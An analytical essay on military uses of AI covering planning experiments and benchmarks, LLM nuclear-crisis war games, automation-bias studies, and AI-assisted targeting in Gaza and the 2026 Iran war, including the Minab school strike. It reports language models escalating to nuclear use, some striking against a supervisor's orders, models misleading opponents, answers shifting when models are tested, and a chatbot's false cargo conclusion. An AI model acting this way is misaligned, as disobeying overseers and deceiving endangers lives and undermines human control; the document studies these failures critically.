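This striking result in the machine's favour calls for caution. The Air Force both ran the programme and judged the plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, gave other reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the human planners under stress and outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, and one had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data beforehand, but people forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The company behind the best tool had converted all of this material into a form its software could use.

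Some of these conditions make the result more relevant to war. Battles are unfamiliar and stressful, and a program that stores every missile's range has an advantage. But the software also started with a short, tidy set of facts it could treat as true, which a headquarters at war seldom has. The published accounts mention no opponent who tried to feed it false information.

The 97 per cent figure also compares the best of several tools with people in general. A commander needs only one good plan. If a crew writes three plans, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being usable, the chance that at least one is usable is about 86 per cent. The software's advantage is therefore smaller when the commander can tell good plans from bad than when the commander has to take the first one.

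DASH-3 also did little to test the weakness DASH-2 had exposed. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the tools could now account for cloud. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

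### How researchers score a plan

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce more text, can also draft plans. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had one write courses of action for a battle in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II. A commander could comment on a draft, and the model would revise it. Goecks and Waytowich reported that the model produced sound plans faster than both a human expert and programs trained by trial and error in the game.

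To score a plan by simulation, researchers turn it into orders for each unit, run the battle on a computer and award points for the outcome. The choice of points can decide which plan scores higher. Suppose plan A destroys eight enemy units and loses six of its own, while plan B destroys four and loses one. If each enemy unit destroyed adds 10 points and each friendly unit lost subtracts 10, A scores 20 and B scores 30. If each loss subtracts only 5, A scores 50 and B scores 35. People set these values beforehand, as they do a ship's firing threshold. The researchers or the game's programmers also decide how the enemy behaves.

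*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested mission analysis without using simulation. In this stage of planning, a staff reads its orders and intelligence and defines the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 items for grading briefs. Twenty models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words.

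A brief earns 9, 5 or 2 points for each requirement it meets, depending on how important the requirement is, and loses 5 or 9 for each listed mistake. The score is the total divided by the points available. For example, if the requirements are worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and a brief meets the first and last but makes one 5-point mistake, it scores (9 + 2 − 5) / 16, or about 0.38.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right and scored 0.57. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.51. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on requirements met but made the fewest listed mistakes, about three per brief. The test covered only ten crises, so it cannot reliably distinguish between models with similar scores.

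The models did much better at finding facts than at drawing conclusions:

| Where the answer comes from | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| One document states it | 58% |
| The model must combine several facts | 49% |
| The model must infer it | 33% |

The models were especially poor at identifying what a commander still needed to find out, meeting 31 per cent of the requirements for that task. Most failures were omissions. One brief by Claude Opus 5 referred to "willing regional partners" without naming them, although it cited three times a table that named seven governments. An officer who read only the brief would have to go back to the documents to notice the omission, and the model was meant to save that work.

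Some documents contained unconfirmed reports or conflicting figures. The briefs contained the listed mistakes, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as fact, in more than a quarter of the cases where those mistakes were possible. The rate was 44 per cent in the section listing known facts. The experts had set these traps in advance, so the result shows how models handle confusing evidence, but not how they would handle an enemy who studied them and planted reports designed to mislead them.

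The language model GPT-5.6 did the grading. Four trained planners checked 190 of its verdicts, and it agreed with their majority 78 per cent of the time. The planners split evenly on 26 of the 190. None of them wrote a brief, because a good one takes a team a week or more, so nobody can tell whether 62 per cent is better or worse than a human staff would do. DASH-3 did include people for comparison, but tested them on problems that someone else had already defined.

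The test also produced evidence on refusals, which had troubled the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. A content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 in every brief on one crisis and in four of five on another. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded the unfinished briefs as they stood. With those briefs excluded, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5.

### Language models in crises

In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, language models ran fictional countries and chose among actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which argues for restrictions on military AI, every model tested escalated significantly at first. Peaceful actions were still more common, and most models chose violent or nuclear ones only rarely. The paper also summarises a 2025 study of 12 later models,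 including o1 and Claude 3.5. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

These results do not show whether people would have behaved differently. Lamparth and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by giving models and national security experts the same kind of crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) says the study found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts, but *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the study's more cautious wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed significantly with the scenario.

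Payne, a scholar at King's College London, ran the most detailed of these experiments. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played each rival six times and itself once. A turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an intention publicly and chose its actual action in secret.
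4. The program carried out both sides' actions at the same time.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models were not shown these values. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side whose choice was replaced was told that this was an accident.

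In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached 450, the level Payne assigned to the use of tactical nuclear weapons. But some higher levels are threats, so a game could pass 450 without either side using a nuclear weapon. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All-out nuclear war |
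|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | twice, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | once, by choice |

The wins are from games between different models. GPT-5.2 changed most: it was restrained when a game had no deadline, which rivals exploited, but became willing to use nuclear weapons as a deadline approached. It lost six of its 12 games against rivals, including all four without a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, the chance of all four being among the six losses would be 15 in 495, or about 3 per cent. This suggests that deadlines mattered, but Payne had built them into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain some of the change. His practical conclusion that a model that is cautious in one kind of test may not be cautious in another is sound either way.

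The models in Payne's games also misled each other. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but often went further once nuclear weapons were involved. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear attack just before the deadline. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2's threats usually came to nothing. Payne could not tell whether GPT-5.2 had planned the surprise, but Gemini was misled either way. An enemy that changes its radio habits before an attack poses a similar problem.

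The models often predicted an opponent's moves well until the opponent changed its behaviour. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions missed by an average of 85 points on a scale of nearly 1,100. An adviser that predicts routine moves well could be useful, but it could also make a commander more confident just before its predictions fail. Deception in the games was also limited. Players could bluff through announcements, but they could not jam a radar, plant a false report or corrupt another player's data.

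### What a war game can show

Payne's games show that models can choose a nuclear attack in a crisis, and that a deadline may make this more likely. Researchers can also replay a game with one condition changed, which no one can do with a war. But a few games cannot show how often something would happen, just as the sinking of the fleet in Millennium Challenge could not.

Claude never chose all-out nuclear war in 14 appearances, counting its game against itself as two. By the testing calculation applied earlier to missile defence, this result supports 90 per cent confidence only that Claude would choose it in fewer than about 15 per cent of similar games. A government would want a far lower figure, and real crises would differ from these games.

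The rules and instructions also influence the players. Payne told some models that their leader was unpredictable, or that an opportunity might not come again. Every game between rivals ended with a winner and a loser, so a losing side had little reason to compromise. A person in the same role might have escalated too, but Payne had no human players for comparison. People who play war games know that nobody will die, and a model has no life or family to lose in a game or a real war. Payne describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial and sees them mainly as a way to study how models reason.

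His three models are no longer among the strongest. MA-Bench included newer ones from the same companies, but it tested how well they defined a problem, not whether they would start a nuclear war. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) evaluates frontier models, the most capable at a given time, on scenarios about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. Such tests need to be repeated often because the frontier models change.

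Researchers have also begun to examine the tests themselves. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* notes that Payne's games were all in English and investigates whether prompting in another language could make models more restrained. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) examines how testing affects a model's answers. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gives models the same briefings and options that human participants received in crisis exercises, which allows a fairer comparison than a game written only for machines. If changing the language or setting alters a model's advice, a good result on one version of a test is a poor guide to what the model will advise a real headquarters.

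### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

The usual safeguard against bad advice is a person who can reject it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested this safeguard with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, said to come from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still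 in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate knowledge of AI relied on it most. They combined each person's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI into one index. People at the bottom of the index had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm. That chance rose to 25 per cent in the middle and fell to 16 per cent at the top. The researchers compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to see what a system can do but not to see its limits. Participants also changed their answers more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

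These percentages measure how often people changed their minds, not how often they were wrong to do so. Someone who abandons a wrong answer after good advice has used the machine properly. The lower figure among the most knowledgeable people could mean that they rejected more bad advice, more good advice, or both.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) separated good advice from bad. In May 2025 they gave the task from an earlier survey to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 of the survey's participants who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They concentrated on the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer. When the algorithm was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and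 knowledge of AI.

This result supports the view that training can control automation bias. The cadets got 77 per cent of answers right during practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and they knew more about AI. The researchers controlled for both, but could not show which part of a cadet's education made the difference. They also surveyed the civilians three years before the cadets, when AI chatbots were not yet widespread.

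The study's finding about the opposite mistake, rejecting the algorithm's correct advice, is less secure. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did this in 44 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45 per cent. But 236 cadets each played five easy rounds with a four in nine chance of AI advice, so they should have received it about 524 times. The comparison covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who kept their answer in those rounds had not rejected any advice, so the real rate of unjustified distrust was probably much lower.

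The same problem does not undermine the result on bad advice. Wrong advice contradicts a participant only if the participant's first answer was right. The cadets were probably right more often, so they had more chances to be misled, yet they were misled less often.

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Their subjects were cadets looking at photographs of aircraft, so the results may not hold for serving officers in battle. Earlier surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which Kahn and colleagues summarise, found that some military respondents trusted AI in principle but took a conservative view of how armed forces should use and supervise it. Those surveys measured opinions, so they could not show how officers act days into an operation, after the software has repeatedly been right. Kahn and colleagues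 cite research in which people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The experiment also did not test the other form of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, although omissions were the most common failure in MA-Bench. The wrong advice was random, whereas an enemy would try to cause mistakes where they would do the most damage.

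The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. It made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues see giving more weight to the adviser described as tested as well-calibrated trust, and it would be in an army with honest and realistic testing. In the experiment, however, the cadets had no way to check the description, and it had no connection with accuracy because the researchers had decided at random which advice was right.

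## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran, 2023–2026

Israeli officers checked AI-assisted targets for real attacks in the Gaza war that began in October 2023, and American officers did the same in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Unlike the West Point cadets, these officers could hurt people by following bad advice. Neither government has published its records of these checks, so outsiders depend mostly on anonymous officials, along with satellite pictures, videos and missile fragments.

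### How a place becomes a target

Before an air campaign, a military staff prepares a list of places to attack. Under American doctrine, analysts begin with what the commander wants to achieve, such as keeping an enemy navy out of a strait, and look for sites whose loss would help. They keep a file on each site with its coordinates and function and the evidence for both. Other analysts *vet* the file by checking its facts. Lawyers and planners then *validate* the target by checking that an attack would serve the commander's purpose and that the law and the rules of engagement allow it. Specialists choose the weapon, the aiming point and the hour, and estimate how many civilians the attack would harm. Finally, a commander approves the attack and a crew carries it out.

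Armed forces keep many of these files for years, because naval bases seldom move. But a file describes a site as it was when somebody last checked. Its coordinates may be accurate to within a few metres even though the building there now has a different use. Lawyers who rely on the file's description will not notice the change, so the analysts who vet the file are mainly responsible for catching it.

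In May 1999, human errors made without AI led an American bomber to hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building while trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. Several checks on the target then failed, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake did not have the embassy's current address.

Software now assists at most stages of targeting. Programs can search pictures for vehicles, link a telephone to its owner, rank sites by importance, match targets with weapons and draft the paperwork. This speeds up target production, but it speeds up vetting only if the software has newer evidence to compare with the target's file and someone has designed it to make that comparison.

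### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the fullest accounts of Israel's targeting software in +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, as "A mass assassination factory" (2023) and "Lavender" (2024). For "Lavender", he interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke anonymously. The Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while the Lavender system marks people.

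The Israeli army has spoken openly about Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said in 2023 that intelligence staff used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that the new system produced 100 a day during the fighting of 2021. The army described Gospel's output as a recommendation to an analyst, and wanted it to match the analyst's identification completely. A high rate of agreement would show that the program produces the same targets as analysts, but not that the analysts are right. The army has not published Gospel's error rate.

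According to Abraham's sources, Lavender used mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people to score each person from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they belonged to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers trained it on data about known members so that it could find other people with similar traits. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of useful traits, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones and addresses. In a war, these traits also fit many ordinary people, who flee their homes and borrow phones. One source complained that the training data had included civil defence workers. If so, the program may have learned to give higher scores to people like them.

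Officers set a threshold score for inclusion on the list and changed it during the war. At its peak the list had about 37,000 names. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent belonged to people with links to Hamas. Commanders then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who should not have been on it. If that rate came from a sample of, say, 300 names, the true figure could be between about 2,400 and 5,000 from chance alone. The sampled names were checked for links to Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so some people could have passed the check without being fighters.

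An average error rate also hides the effect of lowering the threshold. Suppose a strict threshold gives 20,000 names, of which 5 per cent are wrong (these figures are invented), and a looser one gives 37,000, of which 10 per cent are wrong. The looser threshold adds 17,000 names, and 2,700 of them, about 16 per cent, are wrong. An officer who has heard that the system is 90 per cent accurate would be too confident about these added people, who have the weakest evidence against them.

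One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each name and did dozens a day. He mainly checked that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. At that speed, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. The check would remove women whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but it would not catch a policeman or a man with the same name as a militant.

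Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, where he was easier to find. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one junior militant. In 100 attacks, a 10 per cent error rate would mean ten wrongly chosen men, but the allowance would permit as many as 2,000 other deaths. On this account, the limit commanders set, which corresponds to the costs in the strike threshold discussed earlier, could do far more harm than mistakes in choosing targets. Sources also said that, because of delays between the alert and the bombing, some attacks killed a family after the man had left.

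The Israeli army denied much of this, telling the Guardian in April 2024 that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. Its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected harm to civilians from each attack.

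The first part of this denial is hard to reconcile with what a Unit 8200 officer said at a conference at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. He described software that searched for people who resembled known militants, and said the unit had used it in 2021. The statement about the rules may be accurate, but it does not refute Abraham's sources, who described what officers did under pressure. Six sources are too few to establish how common the 20-second check was, and no outside body has examined the logs that would show it.

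If the sources are right, Lavender in practice decided which men went on the list, within a threshold and an allowance for civilian deaths that people had set, whereas the software only advised if the army is right. An officer approved each target in both accounts, so whether the software decided or advised depends on what the officer did before approving.

### Maven on the first day of the Iran war

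Project Maven began as an effort to recognise objects in video. The journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that Maven's first chief, a colonel, wanted a project that could demonstrate the future of war. By 2026, Palantir's Maven Smart System combined more than 150 data sources. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes planners who use one program to prepare strike plans in minutes by clicking, dragging and dropping, work that used to take hours or days. Military Times adds that Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages.

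The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had chosen many of the targets beforehand, so they did not have to make decisions at that pace. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them.

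Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven at the time, but accounts of what it contributed conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times reports that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications, and that the software as a whole generated hundreds of coordinates. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. The figure of 1,000 may also come from confusing the targets the software proposed with those American forces struck.

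In the Pentagon's most recently disclosed figures, from 2024 and quoted by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The software may have improved since. These figures matter most when it searches for tanks or launchers, and less for fixed sites that analysts entered in a database years ago.

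Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that AI helped his staff go through huge amounts of information and that people had the final say over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. This is consistent with the other accounts, in which Maven advised on targets and made the pace of the strikes possible. The administration had demanded that pace by ordering an overwhelming first day.

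### The school in Minab

On that first day, 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The number of dead is uncertain. The most detailed count, by the general prosecutor in Minab, lists 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a teacher (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), gives a slightly higher number of children. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), gives the highest total.

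| Source | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, April (DeCamp) | 156 | 120 students |
| Bloomberg, September (Los Angeles Times) | more than 150 | at least 123 |
| UN and Iranian officials, March (Military Times) | at least 168 | more than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Klare, May | over 170 | most of the dead |
| Members of Congress, October (Office of Rep. Crow) | 175 | 120 |

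The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls, but *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*, an article in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, reports that most of the children were girls. The sources agree much more closely on the number of children than on the total.

Strong public evidence indicates that the missiles were American. Just Security lists a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next to the school on the same day, and pictures of fragments that experts matched to a Tomahawk. No other country in the war is known to operate Tomahawks. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime. The United States has not accepted responsibility. President Trump once suggested that Iran was to blame, and said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

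Almost everything known about how the mistake happened comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg spoke to officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, and to more than two dozen other people about targeting procedures or background. The officials involved in the investigation are well placed to know what happened, but they could share only part of its findings, and nobody outside the government can check their account against the report.

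### How an old mistake survived until the attack

The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall separating the school from the compound was built between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, quoted by Military Times. By 2017 the school had its own entrances, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch, brightly painted walls and play markings. The school had a website and was active on social media. American files still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

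According to Bloomberg's sources, at least one American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database that planners use for targeting. The note did not affect the site's classification, and nobody has publicly explained why it went no further.

The targeting staff also used images that were about seven years old and did not show the school, according to the Free Press Journal, which cites Bloomberg and the New York Times. Images of that age would date from about 2019, when commercial satellites had already photographed the pitch and the walls. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the military's images were older than reported, lacked the detail, or showed a playground that people expecting a naval facility did not recognise.

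Staff had further chances to find the mistake in 2026. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that the Americans had not checked this target with Israel, which was fighting in the same campaign. An image specialist could have compared new satellite pictures with old ones, but Semafor could not establish whether anyone had asked for this comparison.

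The site was entered into Maven under its old classification, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials in the investigation said that staff used Maven to do much of the work on target lists in several minutes, when it had taken hours in earlier conflicts. The Free Press Journal reports that the people involved remained highly confident that the site was a military facility. If they all relied on the same database, their agreement was little additional evidence, like that of the *Vincennes* crew members who may have repeated one another's report of a descending aircraft.

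Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent overall, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials said planners had also decided not to involve the specialists. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not mandatory. They include mapping a target's civilian surroundings, so a reviewer might have found the school's website, but the officials could not say whether a review would have been enough.

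Planners probably had time for better checks. If an analyst needed an hour to compare a file with recent images, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to excuse when the targets are planned in advance and the attacker chooses when to begin. Staff could also have checked the oldest files first, since an ordinary program without AI can list every target whose pictures are more than two years old.

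### Whether Maven was at fault

According to the officials, some people at Centcom expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. It's not clear why they expected this. If they took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound, this was the form of automation bias that the aircraft-recognition experiments did not test.

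A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data its software uses or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that people who use such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract. Palantir may be right about the contract, but headquarters staff act on what they believe a program does. Palantir had employees at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so it was in a position to correct any mistaken beliefs it knew about.

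Former military officials told Semafor that people were to blame, because people had maintained the stale data. The officials who spoke to the New York Times in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause, and called the strike a common and sometimes devastating kind of human error. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, also blamed human error, although he had no inside knowledge of the case. They could be right, since much the same thing happened in Belgrade without Maven.

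Bloomberg's sources, speaking six months later when the investigation was nearly complete, named over-reliance on AI as one cause among several. The two accounts are compatible. People had classified the site and failed to correct the file, and no reporting shows that software mistook the school for a base. Maven then recommended the site for the first day and helped shorten the process in which somebody might have looked again, but the available reporting does not show that it made the decision. Nobody can say whether a slower staff would have found the school, since they could have made the same mistake with the same old pictures. A shorter target list might have left the site out.

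Palantir has since changed the software. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that should disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The person said this had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many it missed, or how many sound targets it flagged. Maven might detect a new wall in an image, but it can't find a note in a system it isn't connected to.

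The new check could leave more wrong sites on the list if analysts rely on it too much. Suppose a list contains ten wrong sites and analysts find seven, leaving three. Software that finds half of what they miss would reduce this to one or two. But if the analysts trust the software, look less carefully and find only two, the software will find four of the remaining eight and leave four, one more than the analysts would have left without it. These figures are invented, but Centcom could measure the real ones by planting outdated files in a practice list and counting how many its staff find with and without the software.

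### Responses in Washington

On 12 March, within two weeks of the attack, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the Pentagon had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon gave no public answer, citing its continuing investigation. The same month, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven an official long-term programme and told all the services to adopt it by September. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* summarises a CNN report that a separate review of the intelligence had also been delayed.

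The legal dispute is about the duty to take precautions, which requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The UN mission found that the United States' failure in this duty "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence, if confirmed, showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Software affects what is feasible. If a program can compare 1,000 files with new pictures in an afternoon, a force that has such a program has less excuse for not checking. Karen Gibson, a retired general who once directed intelligence at Centcom, said in March that a commander, not a machine or a software engineer, would ultimately be responsible for a strike.

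At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold back the Minab report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing.

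A bill from the House Armed Services Committee would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it. That may achieve little by itself, because the 30 days start only once the Pentagon says the investigation is finished, and officials have called it nearly complete for months. The Senate's draft also seeks the release of the Minab report and of other investigations into civilian harm. In November Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, used a special procedure to bring articles of impeachment against Hegseth to the House floor. One article accuses him of dismantling the safeguards for civilians and cites Minab.

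### The Chinese ship

During the same war, an AI chatbot's mistake brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN reported this on 18 September 2026, citing four anonymous sources, and no official has confirmed it publicly. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises how it happened:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
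2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the format of a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated in the military during the spring, and officers treated it like any other.
5. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.

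Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked at the report more closely and found that AI had helped write it and had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the ship continued its voyage. The published summaries do not explain why officials looked again, so it is unclear whether a required check worked or somebody happened to have doubts. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the error to the analyst, not the chatbot, which is fair insofar as the analyst sent the identification on.

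The formatting probably made the mistake more dangerous. Readers who see a chatbot's answer on a screen know what kind of source it is, but in the standard format the same answer looks like the work of a trained analyst who has weighed the evidence. If the report had been required to state which conclusions came from AI and link to the original intercepts and manifest, any officer who received it could have repeated the check that finally stopped the operation. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common standard for checking AI output.

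Commanders used the chatbot for advice, but they made the decision to prepare the operation themselves and had hours or days to question the report. Boarding a ship also takes time, and people can call it off at any moment until they reach the deck. In the Minab case, nobody at Centcom looked at the school again before the missiles hit it. One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war". That is a guess about how China would have reacted, but an armed search of a Chinese ship for nuclear parts that were not there would at least have caused a serious diplomatic dispute.
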